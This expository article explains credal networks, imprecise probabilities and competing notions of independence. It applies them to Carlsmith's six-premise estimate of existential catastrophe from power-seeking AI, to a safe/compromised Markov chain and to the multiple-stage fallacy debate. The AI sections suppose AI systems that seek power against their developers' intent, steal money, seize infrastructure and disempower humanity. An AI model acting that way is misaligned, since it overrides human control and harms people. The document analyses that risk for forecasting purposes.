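# Independence assumptions for combining imprecise probability estimates in credal networks, with applications to AI risk

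## Probability intervals, credal networks and what independence can mean

A credal network is a graph of linked uncertain events in which each probability may be a range instead of a single number. It generalises the Bayesian network to problems where data are scarce or experts disagree. An analyst uses the ranges to calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability of a final outcome, such as a landslide that reaches a village or a catastrophe in which an advanced AI system gets past every safeguard. The bounds depend on the ranges, the shape of the graph and sometimes what the analyst means by calling two events independent. Independence has one standard meaning for single-number probabilities but several for ranges, and these can lead to different bounds and very different computing times.

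### From an interval to a set of distributions

Suppose an expert can say only that component A of a safety system fails with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. Such judgements are common. In 1951 US intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When they were pressed for odds, their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20, or probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8 (Mauá and Cozman, *Thirty years of credal networks*, 2020).

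The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that the stated estimates allow, and the *upper probability* is the largest. For the failure of A, they are 0.05 and 0.2. The upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability of its opposite, so the expert's estimates also imply a probability between 0.8 and 0.95 that A works.

Each number in the interval corresponds to one probability distribution over the two outcomes "A fails" and "A works". These distributions form a *credal set*, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions compatible with what is known. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, here 0.05 and 0.2. "Convex" means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. An *extreme point* is a member that is not a weighted average of other members, and the expert's set has two, at 0.05 and 0.2. A *vacuous*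 credal set contains every distribution, so the probability of failure may be anything from 0 to 1. It represents knowing nothing, which is different from assigning a probability of one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a coin known to be fair, which gets the single value 0.5, and a coin of unknown bias, which gets the whole interval from 0 to 1. Someone restricted to single numbers would assign 0.5 to both.

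For a yes/no event, the interval and the credal set carry the same information, but with three or more outcomes they no longer do. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probabilities of drawing black and of drawing yellow each lie between 0 and 2/3, and they must add up to 2/3. The credal set includes this constraint on their sum, which is lost when each probability is given as a separate interval.

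A probability or an expected value is a weighted sum, and over a set with flat sides a weighted sum reaches its minimum and maximum at the set's extreme points, or corners. An analyst can therefore find the bounds by checking only the corners, but there may be many of them. *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) describes a family of sets whose corners double in number with each added constraint. In that family, a variable with eleven values, ten of them capped at a probability of 1/11, has 1,024 corners. Yes/no events avoid this problem because an interval has only two ends.

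### From a Bayesian network to a credal network

A Bayesian network begins with a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead from a node back to itself. Each node is a variable, here usually an event that happens or does not. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a *parent* of Y. The *descendants* of a node are all the nodes reachable from it along the arrows. The graph represents a set of independence claims known as the Markov condition: given the values of its parents, each variable is independent of all its other non-descendants.

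Mauá and Cozman draw the reasoning about Yugoslavia as a graph of eight events. A coup and the assassination of Tito, the Yugoslav leader, are the parents of a regime change. The regime change is the parent of a Soviet decision to invade, and that decision is the parent of an attack, a military build-up and a rise in propaganda. The attack and the build-up are the parents of the invasion. Under the Markov condition, once you know whether the regime changed, learning whether Tito was assassinated gives you no further information about the decision. The graph also makes the assassination and the coup independent, so an analyst who finds that unreasonable has to add an arrow between them.

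With the Markov condition in place, the probability of a complete scenario is a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ is the set of values that the scenario gives to the parents of the variable Xᵢ. Eight yes/no events have 256 possible scenarios, so a full table would need 255 separate numbers, while the graph needs 18.

A *credal network* keeps the graph of a Bayesian network but replaces each local distribution P(Xᵢ | paᵢ) with a credal set, K(Xᵢ | paᵢ), one for each combination of the parents' values. A Bayesian network is the special case in which every local set contains a single distribution. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (Cozman, 2013) gives a small example, a chain of four yes/no events, W → X → Y → Z. The probability of W is between 0.2 and 0.3. The probability of X is between 0.1 and 0.2 if W happens and between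 0.8 and 0.9 if it does not, and Y and Z have similar pairs of intervals.

In a Bayesian network, the graph and the local probabilities determine exactly one joint distribution, but in a credal network, the graph and the local credal sets do not determine a joint credal set, because the Markov condition does not specify which definition of independence to use. Cozman complains that this makes it hard to tell exactly what a credal network represents.

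### Four assumptions, from weakest to strongest

Let the system have a second component, B, whose probability of failure also lies between 0.05 and 0.2.

*Unknown dependence* is the absence of any assumption about how the two failures are related. Arithmetic alone still limits the probability that both happen. If A fails with probability p and B with probability q, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B both fail) ≤ min(p, q).

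Two failures that each have probability 0.1 may thus never coincide or always coincide, so the probability of both can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that picking a single value in this range goes beyond the evidence, unless the evidence also covers how the events interact.

*Epistemic irrelevance* is the first real restriction. A is epistemically irrelevant to B if learning whether A failed leaves the credal set for B unchanged. For example, if B's probability of failure was between 0.05 and 0.2 before, it is still between 0.05 and 0.2 after. Because the condition applies to the set and not to each distribution in it, B may still be more likely to fail when A has failed, as long as both of its conditional probabilities stay inside the interval. De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, calls this "almost" stochastic independence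 (stochastic independence is the ordinary kind) and thinks it is more realistic wherever people assume exact independence only because it makes the mathematics easier.

Irrelevance can hold in one direction only, so that learning about A leaves B's interval unchanged but learning about B can change A's considerably. Suppose A fails with probability 0.2, and B fails with probability 0.2 when A fails and 0.05 when A works. Both values for B lie in its interval, so this distribution is compatible with the irrelevance of A to B. Both components fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and B fails alone with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Given that B failed, the probability that A also failed is therefore one half, far outside A's original interval.

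De Bock argues that this asymmetry is natural, though it may seem odd to readers used to ordinary probability, where independence is symmetric. If learning Y tells you nothing about X, there is no obvious reason why learning X must tell you nothing about Y. People who build networks also attach meaning to the direction of an arrow. They draw smoking → lung cancer → test result and would object to the reversed graph. Reversing the arrows changes the graph's independence claims under epistemic irrelevance, but not in a Bayesian network.

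*Epistemic independence* is irrelevance in both directions. It excludes the distribution above, in which B's failure pushed A to one half, but milder correlations survive. Imagine 1,000 uses of the system with these results:

| | B fails | B works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fails | 9 | 51 |
| A works | 47 | 893 |

B fails in 15% of the uses when A fails and in 5% of the others. A fails in about 16% of the uses when B fails and in about 5.4% of the others. All four rates lie between 0.05 and 0.2, so the table is compatible with epistemic independence. Yet the components fail together nine times, while the expected number under ordinary independence is between three and four.

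*Strong independence* requires A and B to be independent in the ordinary sense, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), under every extreme point of the joint credal set. The requirement is limited to extreme points because a mixture of two distributions under which A and B are independent usually does not keep them independent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people both consider X and Y independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The average of their distributions gives each event 1/2 but gives the two together 5/18, where independence would require 1/4. A convex set contains all such averages, so in general A and B cannot be independent under every distribution in it. According to *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014), requiring independence at the extreme points is as close to full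 independence as convexity allows.

Some researchers instead drop convexity and require ordinary independence in every member of the set, a condition called *complete independence*. De Bock prefers this condition as more intuitive and does not see why most authors choose the convex version. The choice makes little practical difference, because adding mixtures to a set does not change its lower and upper probabilities.

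Strong independence implies epistemic independence, which implies epistemic irrelevance, but neither converse holds. *A survey of concepts of independence for imprecise probabilities* (Couso, Moral and Walley, 2000) compares six definitions of independence.

### The strong and the epistemic extension

A joint credal set that satisfies all the constraints of a network is an *extension* of it. Two extensions dominate the literature. The *strong extension* is the joint credal set that the network defines under strong independence:

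Kₛ = co { P : P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ), with each P(Xᵢ | paᵢ) an extreme point of K(Xᵢ | paᵢ) }

Here ∏ᵢ is the product over all variables, and "co" (for convex hull) adds every mixture of the distributions in the braces. Choosing one extreme point from each local credal set gives an ordinary Bayesian network. The strong extension contains the joint distributions of all the networks that can be formed this way, along with their mixtures. Cozman's four-event chain has seven intervals with two endpoints each, so its strong extension is the convex hull of 2⁷ = 128 Bayesian networks.

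The *epistemic extension* is the largest joint credal set that satisfies the network's epistemic irrelevance statements and its local intervals:

Kₑ = { P : P(Xᵢ | ndᵢ) lies in K(Xᵢ | paᵢ), for every variable Xᵢ and every ndᵢ }

Here ndᵢ stands for the values of all the non-descendants of Xᵢ, including its parents. Whatever these values are, the probability of Xᵢ must lie in the interval for its parents' values, but it can vary within that interval as the other non-descendants change. In the strong extension, each of the 128 networks has one fixed probability in the interval for given parents' values.

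Unknown dependence has a set of its own, Kᵤ, which contains every joint distribution that respects the local intervals and nothing more. The three sets are nested:

Kₛ ⊆ Kₑ ⊆ Kᵤ

In a Bayesian network, Xᵢ is independent of its other non-descendants given its parents, so P(Xᵢ | ndᵢ) equals P(Xᵢ | paᵢ), which lies in the local set. Every Bayesian network in the definition of Kₛ therefore belongs to Kₑ. Multiplying out the denominators turns the conditions that define Kₑ into linear inequalities, so mixtures of its members are also members, and Kₑ contains all of Kₛ. Kᵤ in turn contains Kₑ, because P(Xᵢ | paᵢ) is an average of P(Xᵢ | ndᵢ) over the values of the other non-descendants. For any member of Kₑ, every term of that average lies in the local set, and so does the average, because the set is convex.

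Kₑ is usually strictly larger than Kₛ, and the table of 1,000 uses gives an example. If A fails at a rate of 0.06 and B at 0.056, any mixture of independent distributions inside the two intervals gives a joint failure probability of at most 0.0042, but the table has 0.009. The table's distribution is therefore outside the strong extension of two unconnected components, although it belongs to the epistemic one.

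If irrelevance must hold in both directions throughout a network, the network also has a largest extension, which lies between Kₛ and Kₑ. Cozman reports that for the four-event chain this extension has more than six million extreme points, while the strong extension has 128.

Because the sets of distributions are nested, a stronger assumption can narrow the bounds but never widen them. A lower probability is a minimum over a set of distributions and an upper probability is a maximum, so removing distributions from the set cannot lower the minimum or raise the maximum. Both bounds may also stay the same, and Mauá and colleagues prove that the strong and the epistemic extension give identical bounds for some graphs and questions. A narrower interval is not necessarily better, because the true probability may fall outside it if the events are correlated in a way that the stronger assumption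 excludes.

### Dependence between events and dependence between parameters

The strong extension also assumes that the extreme points of the local sets can be combined freely. For example, one of its Bayesian networks has A failing with probability 0.05 and B with probability 0.2. If A and B are two copies of a device whose reliability is unknown, that combination is impossible, because the two probabilities are the same unknown number. This link between the unknown true values of two probabilities is called *parameter dependence*. It differs from dependence between events, which occurs, for instance, when the failure of A overloads B. Identical devices in separate buildings may have fully linked parameters and no causal connection.

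Parameter dependence changes the bounds on some probabilities but not others. If the two failures are independent given their rates, the probability that both devices fail lies between 0.0025 and 0.04, whether or not the rates must be equal. The probability that A fails while B works lies between 0.04 and 0.19 if the rates vary freely, but between 0.0475 and 0.16 if they must be equal. Cozman and Mauá (2020), in *Credal Networks*, call a network without such constraints between parameters *separately specified* and remark that networks with them are not very common.

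The two kinds of dependence become mixed when an analyst replaces an interval with a probability distribution over the unknown rate. Suppose the analyst thinks the devices' shared failure rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.2. Each device then fails with probability 0.125, and multiplying gives about 0.016 for a double failure. The correct figure is the average of 0.05² and 0.2², or about 0.021. The multiplied figure is roughly a quarter too low because the failure of one device is evidence that the shared rate is high, even though neither device influences the other.

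### Two readings of a credal set

Whether strong independence or epistemic irrelevance suits a problem depends in part on what one takes the credal set to be.

On the *sensitivity-analysis* reading, there is one true distribution that we do not know, and the credal set contains the candidates. De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets*, give the usual reasons why we don't know it: experts' time is expensive, panel members disagree, or data are missing in a way that can't be ignored. Strong independence fits this reading well because, if the true model is a Bayesian network with a known graph and unknown probabilities, the candidates are exactly the Bayesian networks with that graph and with probabilities inside the intervals.

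The statistician Peter Walley developed the other reading, on which the set itself describes the belief and no true distribution is presupposed. De Bock explains it through bets. The lower probability of an event is the highest rate at which a person is willing to bet on it. The expert with the interval from 0.05 to 0.2 would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if A fails, would sell such a ticket for 20 cents or more, and at prices in between would do neither. The theory demands *coherence*, which roughly means that nobody can combine bets against this person so as to win for certain. Epistemic irrelevance translates directly into these terms: the expert's prices for bets on B stay the same after news about A. Ordinary independence does not translate, because it is a property of single distributions, and on this reading no single distribution has any standing. (De Bock adds that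 a newer framework, based on choices between options, may yet supply a translation.)

The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted that the two readings are different views of rational belief. His *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985) separates *imprecise* probability, where a definite value is hidden in a "black box", from *indeterminate* probability, where several distributions are all permissible. Ellsberg's urn illustrates the difference. A person first chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black. In a separate choice, the options are $100 if the ball is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people choose red first and black-or-yellow second. No single distribution can justify both choices by expected value, since the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. On Levi's view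 both choices are allowed, because each of the four bets is the best available under some permissible distribution and a person need not use the same distribution for both decisions. The example is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the reply that people suspect whoever offers such a bet of having rigged the odds, a suspicion that a model with ordinary probabilities can accommodate.

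De Cooman and colleagues argue that when the intervals express an expert's beliefs, there is often no ideal Bayesian network behind them, and that strong independence is then inadequate in general, though it may still be a good approximation. Epistemic irrelevance is the cautious choice here because its credal set contains the one produced by strong independence, so its bounds are at least as wide. Cozman argues that strong independence is a mathematical generalisation of the ordinary concept with no direct justification of its own, and that epistemic independence has a clear meaning but can break rules that users of Bayesian networks rely on. One such rule is that in the chain W → X → Y → Z, anyone who knows X learns nothing more about Z from W. Cozman constructs a credal set for this chain that respects every interval and every independence statement in the graph, yet learning W as well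 as X moves the lower probability of Z from about 0.374 to 0.38.

The right reading depends on the problem. The sensitivity-analysis reading suits a failure rate that engineers could measure by testing enough copies of a device. It is a much poorer fit for a forecaster's probability of an event that can happen only once, since it is unclear what the true value would be.

### Origins

Levi, who coined the term "credal set", based a theory of belief on sets of probability distributions in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) was for a long time the most complete account of the subject and did much to spread the term "imprecise probability", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*. The first Bayesian networks to use sets of probabilities in place of single numbers seem to be Lamata and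 Moral's, from 1990. Early authors took the strong extension to be the only possible meaning of such a network. During the 1990s, Walley's influence led researchers to accept that several concepts of independence make sense. Cozman's *Credal networks* (2000), published in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the name that Marco Zaffalon had proposed for these models.

### Terms for the cost of computing

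The two extensions also differ in how much computation their bounds require. *P* is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm can solve in a time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, which usually means that large cases are feasible. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that the class *NP^PP* contains even harder problems. To solve one, a computer would have to guess correctly among a vast number of options and then check the guess by deciding whether some probability exceeds a threshold, which is itself hard. Finding bounds under strong independence has this form, because it involves guessing the right extreme point in each local set and then computing a probability in the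 resulting Bayesian network.

The running time of the standard exact algorithms for Bayesian networks also depends on the shape of the graph. It grows exponentially with *treewidth*, a number that measures how far the graph is from being a tree. In a *polytree*, at most one path joins any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A *tree* is a polytree in which each variable has at most one parent. Treewidth is 1 for a tree, and for a polytree it equals the largest number of parents that any variable has. The Yugoslav graph is not a polytree, because the decision leads to the invasion through both the attack and the build-up, but its treewidth is only 2.

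A small treewidth does not guarantee fast inference in credal networks. The analyst often wants bounds given *evidence*, meaning observed values of some variables. On trees, computing these bounds takes polynomial time under epistemic irrelevance, but Mauá and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard under strong independence.

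## A chain of stages: the six-premise argument for AI catastrophe

The simplest kind of tree is a chain, in which each variable has at most one parent and one child. Many arguments about risk have a similar shape, in which a disaster happens only if every event in a sequence happens. In the Open Philanthropy report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split one path to an AI catastrophe into six premises of this kind and gave each a probability.

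### Six premises and their product

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research or political strategy. They make and carry out plans. Their models of the world are accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". The premises cover the years up to 2070, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

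1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
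5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which means roughly that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Conditioning on the earlier premises affects several of these numbers. Carlsmith thinks premise 4 becomes much more likely once premises 2 and 3 are true, because developers would then be tempted to deploy dangerous systems. The 35% chance that premise 4 is false comes partly from the hope that smaller accidents will have served as warnings. For premise 5, Carlsmith points out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far from the end of human control, but adds that a world where misaligned AI has done that much damage is already in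 a dire state.

Carlsmith treats the figure as tentative. Low-end and high-end estimates for the premises give products ranging from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations are salient. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%. Small increases in the probability of each premise are enough to produce this change. The geometric mean of the six original estimates is 61%. Raising it to 68% gives a product of 10%, and raising it to about 86% gives a product of 40%.

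### Multiplying the ends of the intervals

Suppose an analyst widens each estimate by ten percentage points in both directions, with a cap at 1. The analyst can still multiply, because the chain rule of probability holds for every distribution, whatever the dependence between the events:

P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

If each factor lies in an interval from lᵢ to uᵢ, the product is smallest when every factor is at its lower end and largest when every factor is at its upper end, since no factor is negative. The bounds are therefore l₁ × … × lₙ and u₁ × … × uₙ. For Carlsmith's premises they run from about 1.6% to 12.7%:

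| Premise | Estimate | Interval | Lower bound so far | Upper bound so far | Upper ÷ lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.55–0.75 | 0.550 | 0.750 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.385 | 0.675 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30–0.50 | 0.116 | 0.338 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.55–0.75 | 0.064 | 0.253 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30–0.50 | 0.019 | 0.127 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.85–1.00 | 0.016 | 0.127 | 7.8 |

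This calculation does not assume independence. As a credal network, the argument has an arrow from every premise to every later one. Every non-descendant of a premise is therefore one of its parents, so the Markov condition imposes no restriction. The strong extension, the epistemic extension and the set for unknown dependence are therefore identical, so the choice between them cannot change the bounds.

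The bounds come from setting all the factors to their low ends together, or all to their high ends. This is appropriate when the analyst's errors are in the same direction, as with general overconfidence about AI progress. Carlsmith also tried sampling each premise's probability from a distribution, which narrowed the range a little, but he acknowledges that this missed some correlations.

The chain rule also lets us drop a stage's factor once that stage has happened. Carlsmith invites readers with other forecasts of AI progress to substitute their own probability for premise 1. For a reader who considers premise 1 already true, the point estimate rises from 5% to 8% and the bounds become 2.9% and 16.9%.

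Each stage multiplies the ratio between the two bounds by its own ratio, uᵢ/lᵢ, so the overall ratio grows exponentially with the number of stages. If every stage has an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the ratio is 1.5 after one stage, about 11 after six and about 58 after ten. Over those ten stages, the gap between the bounds shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 0.6. For a catastrophe, the ratio usually matters more than the gap, because the ten-stage bounds, about 1 in 10,000 and 6 in 1,000, may call for very different precautions.

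Ten points of uncertainty also raise the final ratio more when the estimate is small. If research settled premise 5 at exactly 40%, the ratio would fall from 7.8 to 4.7, whereas settling premise 6 at 95% would lower it only to 6.6. For the same reason, an argument with fewer stages does not always give a tighter answer. In an appendix, Carlsmith condenses the argument into three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Widening each by ten points gives a range of 1.4% to 10.1%. The ratio is 7.4, only slightly lower than with six premises, because the condensed premises are less probable.

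### If the estimates are not conditional

Now suppose that the same six intervals come from six specialists, each of whom judged one premise without assuming the others. The chain rule requires P(A₂ | A₁), but the specialists have supplied P(A₂). If nothing is known about how the premises are related, only the *Boole–Fréchet bounds* apply, which extend the two-event inequality for unknown dependence to any number of events.

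The upper bound follows because all the events can happen together only when each of them happens. The probability of the conjunction therefore cannot exceed the probability of the least likely event. For the lower bound, consider how the conjunction can fail. At least one event must fail, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ). Subtracting this sum from 1 gives

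max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

No tighter bounds are possible without further information. The probability that all the events happen equals the upper bound if one random number between 0 and 1 decides them all, with each event happening when the number is below its probability. The least likely event then occurs only when all the others do. The probability equals the lower bound if the failures overlap as little as possible. When the probabilities are intervals, the lower ends go into the left side and the upper ends into the right side.

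The lower ends of the six intervals add up to 3.25, which is less than the 5 that the formula subtracts, so the lower bound is 0. Premises 3 and 5 alone are enough to produce this, since two events with a probability of 0.3 each can be mutually exclusive. The upper bound is 0.5, the upper end for both of these premises. The same six intervals that gave 1.6–12.7% before now give 0–50%. Even Carlsmith's point estimates, read this way, would give 0–40%.

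The wording of the premises makes this high upper bound relevant. Premise 5 is that "this" power-seeking disempowers humanity, so it can be true only if premise 4 is. A specialist who gives 40% as the unconditional probability of such a disempowerment has already allowed for the need to build and deploy the systems first. Multiplying that 40% by the other estimates would count the same obstacles twice.

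An analyst could recover the narrow range by assuming the six premises are strongly independent and multiplying the interval ends as before. That assumption is hard to defend here, because a shared cause such as fierce competition between developers could make several premises true at once. Under the Boole–Fréchet bounds, adding premises makes it harder to keep the lower bound above zero. With six premises, their lower ends must average more than 5/6, or about 83%. With twenty, the average must exceed 95%. An analyst can get a more informative answer from a long chain by asking each specialist a conditional question from the start.

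### A chain in which recovery is possible

The six premises describe a progression toward catastrophe with no steps back. Carlsmith expects that real events may be messier, with AI systems that steal money or seize control of infrastructure before people contain them and tighten the rules. In the six-premise argument, the estimates for premises 4 and 5 must account for all such reversals, but a Markov chain can represent them explicitly. A Markov chain describes a system that moves between states in discrete steps, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. In an *imprecise Markov chain*, each present state has a credal set for the next state instead of a single distribution.

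A system is either safe or compromised. If it is safe, it becomes compromised at the next step with a probability between 0.05 and 0.1. If it is compromised, it stays compromised with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and otherwise someone restores it. If the system starts safe, what is the probability that it is compromised after two steps?

One method is to add up the bounds for the separate paths. De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008) proved in *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* that the bounds for a single complete path are products, as in the six-premise argument. The path safe → safe → compromised has a probability between 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, and the path safe → compromised → compromised has one between 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 and 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lower bounds add up to 0.08 and the upper bounds to 0.185, but both sums are slightly off.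 The upper sum requires the first step to lead to compromise with probability 0.05 on one path and 0.10 on the other, though it is the same step.

The exact method works backwards from the end. Let Uₖ(s) be the upper probability that the system is compromised after k more steps, given that its present state is s. With no steps left, U₀ is 1 for a compromised system and 0 for a safe one. For each further step,

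Uₖ₊₁(s) = max { p × Uₖ(compromised) + (1 − p) × Uₖ(safe) },

where p ranges over the interval for becoming or remaining compromised from state s. The lower probability Lₖ follows the same rule with a minimum. One step before the end, the upper probabilities are 0.1 from a safe state and 0.9 from a compromised one. Two steps before the end, the calculation from a safe state is

U₂(safe) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18
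L₂(safe) = 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0825.

Repeating the rule gives the bounds for longer periods:

| Steps | Starting safe | Starting compromised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.050–0.100 | 0.700–0.900 |
| 2 | 0.083–0.180 | 0.505–0.820 |
| 10 | 0.141–0.446 | 0.154–0.554 |
| Limit | 0.143–0.500 | 0.143–0.500 |

The starting state gradually stops mattering. De Cooman and colleagues proved this for a broad class of imprecise Markov chains, including every chain in which, from some number of steps onwards, each state has a positive upper probability of leading to each other state. The ratio of the bounds from a safe start also levels off, rising from 2 after one step towards 3.5, whereas in a chain of conjunctive stages it can grow without limit. The difference arises because recovery keeps erasing the effect of earlier steps.

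These figures give the chance of being compromised at a particular time. The chance of having been compromised at least once is higher, between 40% and 65% after ten steps from a safe start. If a single compromise does permanent damage, this second probability is the relevant one, and the model should include a state that the system can't leave.

The backward calculation solves one small optimisation per state and step for each bound, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. Ten steps from a known start require about forty optimisations. Without the backward calculation, an analyst would have to choose a transition probability for each of 1,023 possible histories and, with two choices at each, compare 2¹⁰²³ combinations.

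### Why the two kinds of independence agree here

Unlike the six-premise argument, this chain lacks some arrows, such as one from the first state directly to the third, so the definition of independence could matter. Under epistemic irrelevance, but not strong independence, the transition probability can depend on earlier states as long as it stays within the interval for the present state. For example, a system that was compromised and then restored could be more vulnerable than one that was always safe. *A study of imprecise Markov chains* (2014) warns that an imprecise Markov chain is more than a collection of ordinary Markov chains, because it also includes processes without the Markov property.

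This extra freedom doesn't change the bounds on the final state. Mauá and colleagues proved that in a chain X₀ → … → Xₙ the bounds on the last variable are the same under strong independence and epistemic irrelevance, even after an analyst has observed some of the earlier variables. The proof follows the backward calculation. At the last step, the transition probability that makes a compromise most likely depends only on the present state, because the interval and what can happen next both depend only on that state. The same holds at each earlier step in turn. So even when a process is allowed to depend on its history, one that depends only on the present state reaches the extreme values, and such a process already satisfies strong independence.

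For example, if an inspection finds the system compromised, the probability that it is compromised two steps later lies between 0.505 and 0.82 under either assumption. The two assumptions can give different bounds when the evidence comes after the state in question, as Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013) note in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*.

In 2010, de Cooman and colleagues published a polynomial-time algorithm for trees under epistemic irrelevance that takes time proportional to the number of nodes. By the theorem, the bounds under epistemic irrelevance and strong independence coincide for the last variable of a chain, so the algorithm computes the strong-independence bounds for that variable just as fast.

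Different assumptions about a repeated process can give different bounds. If the probability of compromise from a safe state is one unknown constant, the path safe → safe → compromised has a probability between 0.0475 and 0.09, narrower than the 0.045 to 0.095 above. This assumption is parameter dependence, which neither kind of independence includes. It does not affect the two-step total of 0.0825 to 0.18, because each bound on that total uses the same end of the interval at every step.

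### The multiple-stage objection

The stage estimates can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who break an event into stages and multiply the probabilities tend to get answers that are much too low, an error he named the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, illustrates it with a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

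Trump's win does not show that 2% was a bad forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen, and Arbital concedes that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. The comparison between 25% and 75% is more telling. Someone who imagines Trump winning four stages should also imagine learning that the theory behind the low estimates was wrong. Silver knew about conditional probability, but it is hard to revise beliefs enough in response to a hypothetical surprise. The entry adds that people avoid extreme probabilities, so extra stages can push the product for almost anything towards zero, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add some. People also overlook routes to the outcome that skip a stage. Yudkowsky says of the whole approach that "it's a doomed methodology".

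Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman replied that his estimates were conditional and that he knew of no alternative route likely enough to matter. He had wanted cryonics to work and had fixed in advance the probability at which he would sign up. He accepted that updating on imagined successes is difficult and a reason to trust such forecasts less. But he defended the method by pointing to businesses that get better results by estimating what share of people will complete each step of a process and multiplying the shares than by guessing the total directly.

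The business example differs from the AI argument in a way that weakens its support for the method. A company can get conditional estimates by measuring each share among people who have reached that step, but nobody can observe a sample of worlds in which misaligned AI has caused $1 trillion of damage. Yudkowsky's case against the method rests on very few examples, and Kaufman is right that it would take many more to find out whether the method helps or hurts on average.

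Carlsmith takes the objection seriously and wrote the three-premise version partly to test it. He also replies in the report that a forecaster who avoids stages may hide the number of things that have to happen. Both versions give about 5%, but this is weak reassurance because Carlsmith wrote both and tried to make the numbers consistent.

Intervals deal well with the reluctance to state extreme probabilities. Someone who will not say 95% can say "between 70% and 100%", so the upper bound on the product does not shrink merely because the forecaster was modest. If Silver had given Trump between 30% and 90% at each stage, the product would have run from 0.07% to 53%. That range avoids false precision but is nearly useless. Intervals solve the problem only if their upper ends can reach 1. If a forecaster habitually stops at 90%, even the upper bound on the product falls below 1% after 44 stages.

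Insufficient updating puts the true conditional probability outside the interval. Suppose that in a world that had already suffered the damage in premise 4, a well-informed observer would give premise 5 a probability of 70% instead of 40%. The product becomes 9%, still inside the range of 1.6% to 12.7%, although 70% is far outside the interval for that premise. But if the estimates for premises 3, 4 and 5 are each 20 points too low, the correct product is 15%, which is above the range. Ten-point margins can allow for one error of this kind, but not several in the same direction, which is what the objection predicts. An analyst who takes the objection seriously should raise the upper ends of the intervals for the later stages in particular. Using the Boole–Fréchet bounds instead would be safe only if the specialists' unconditional estimates were sound.

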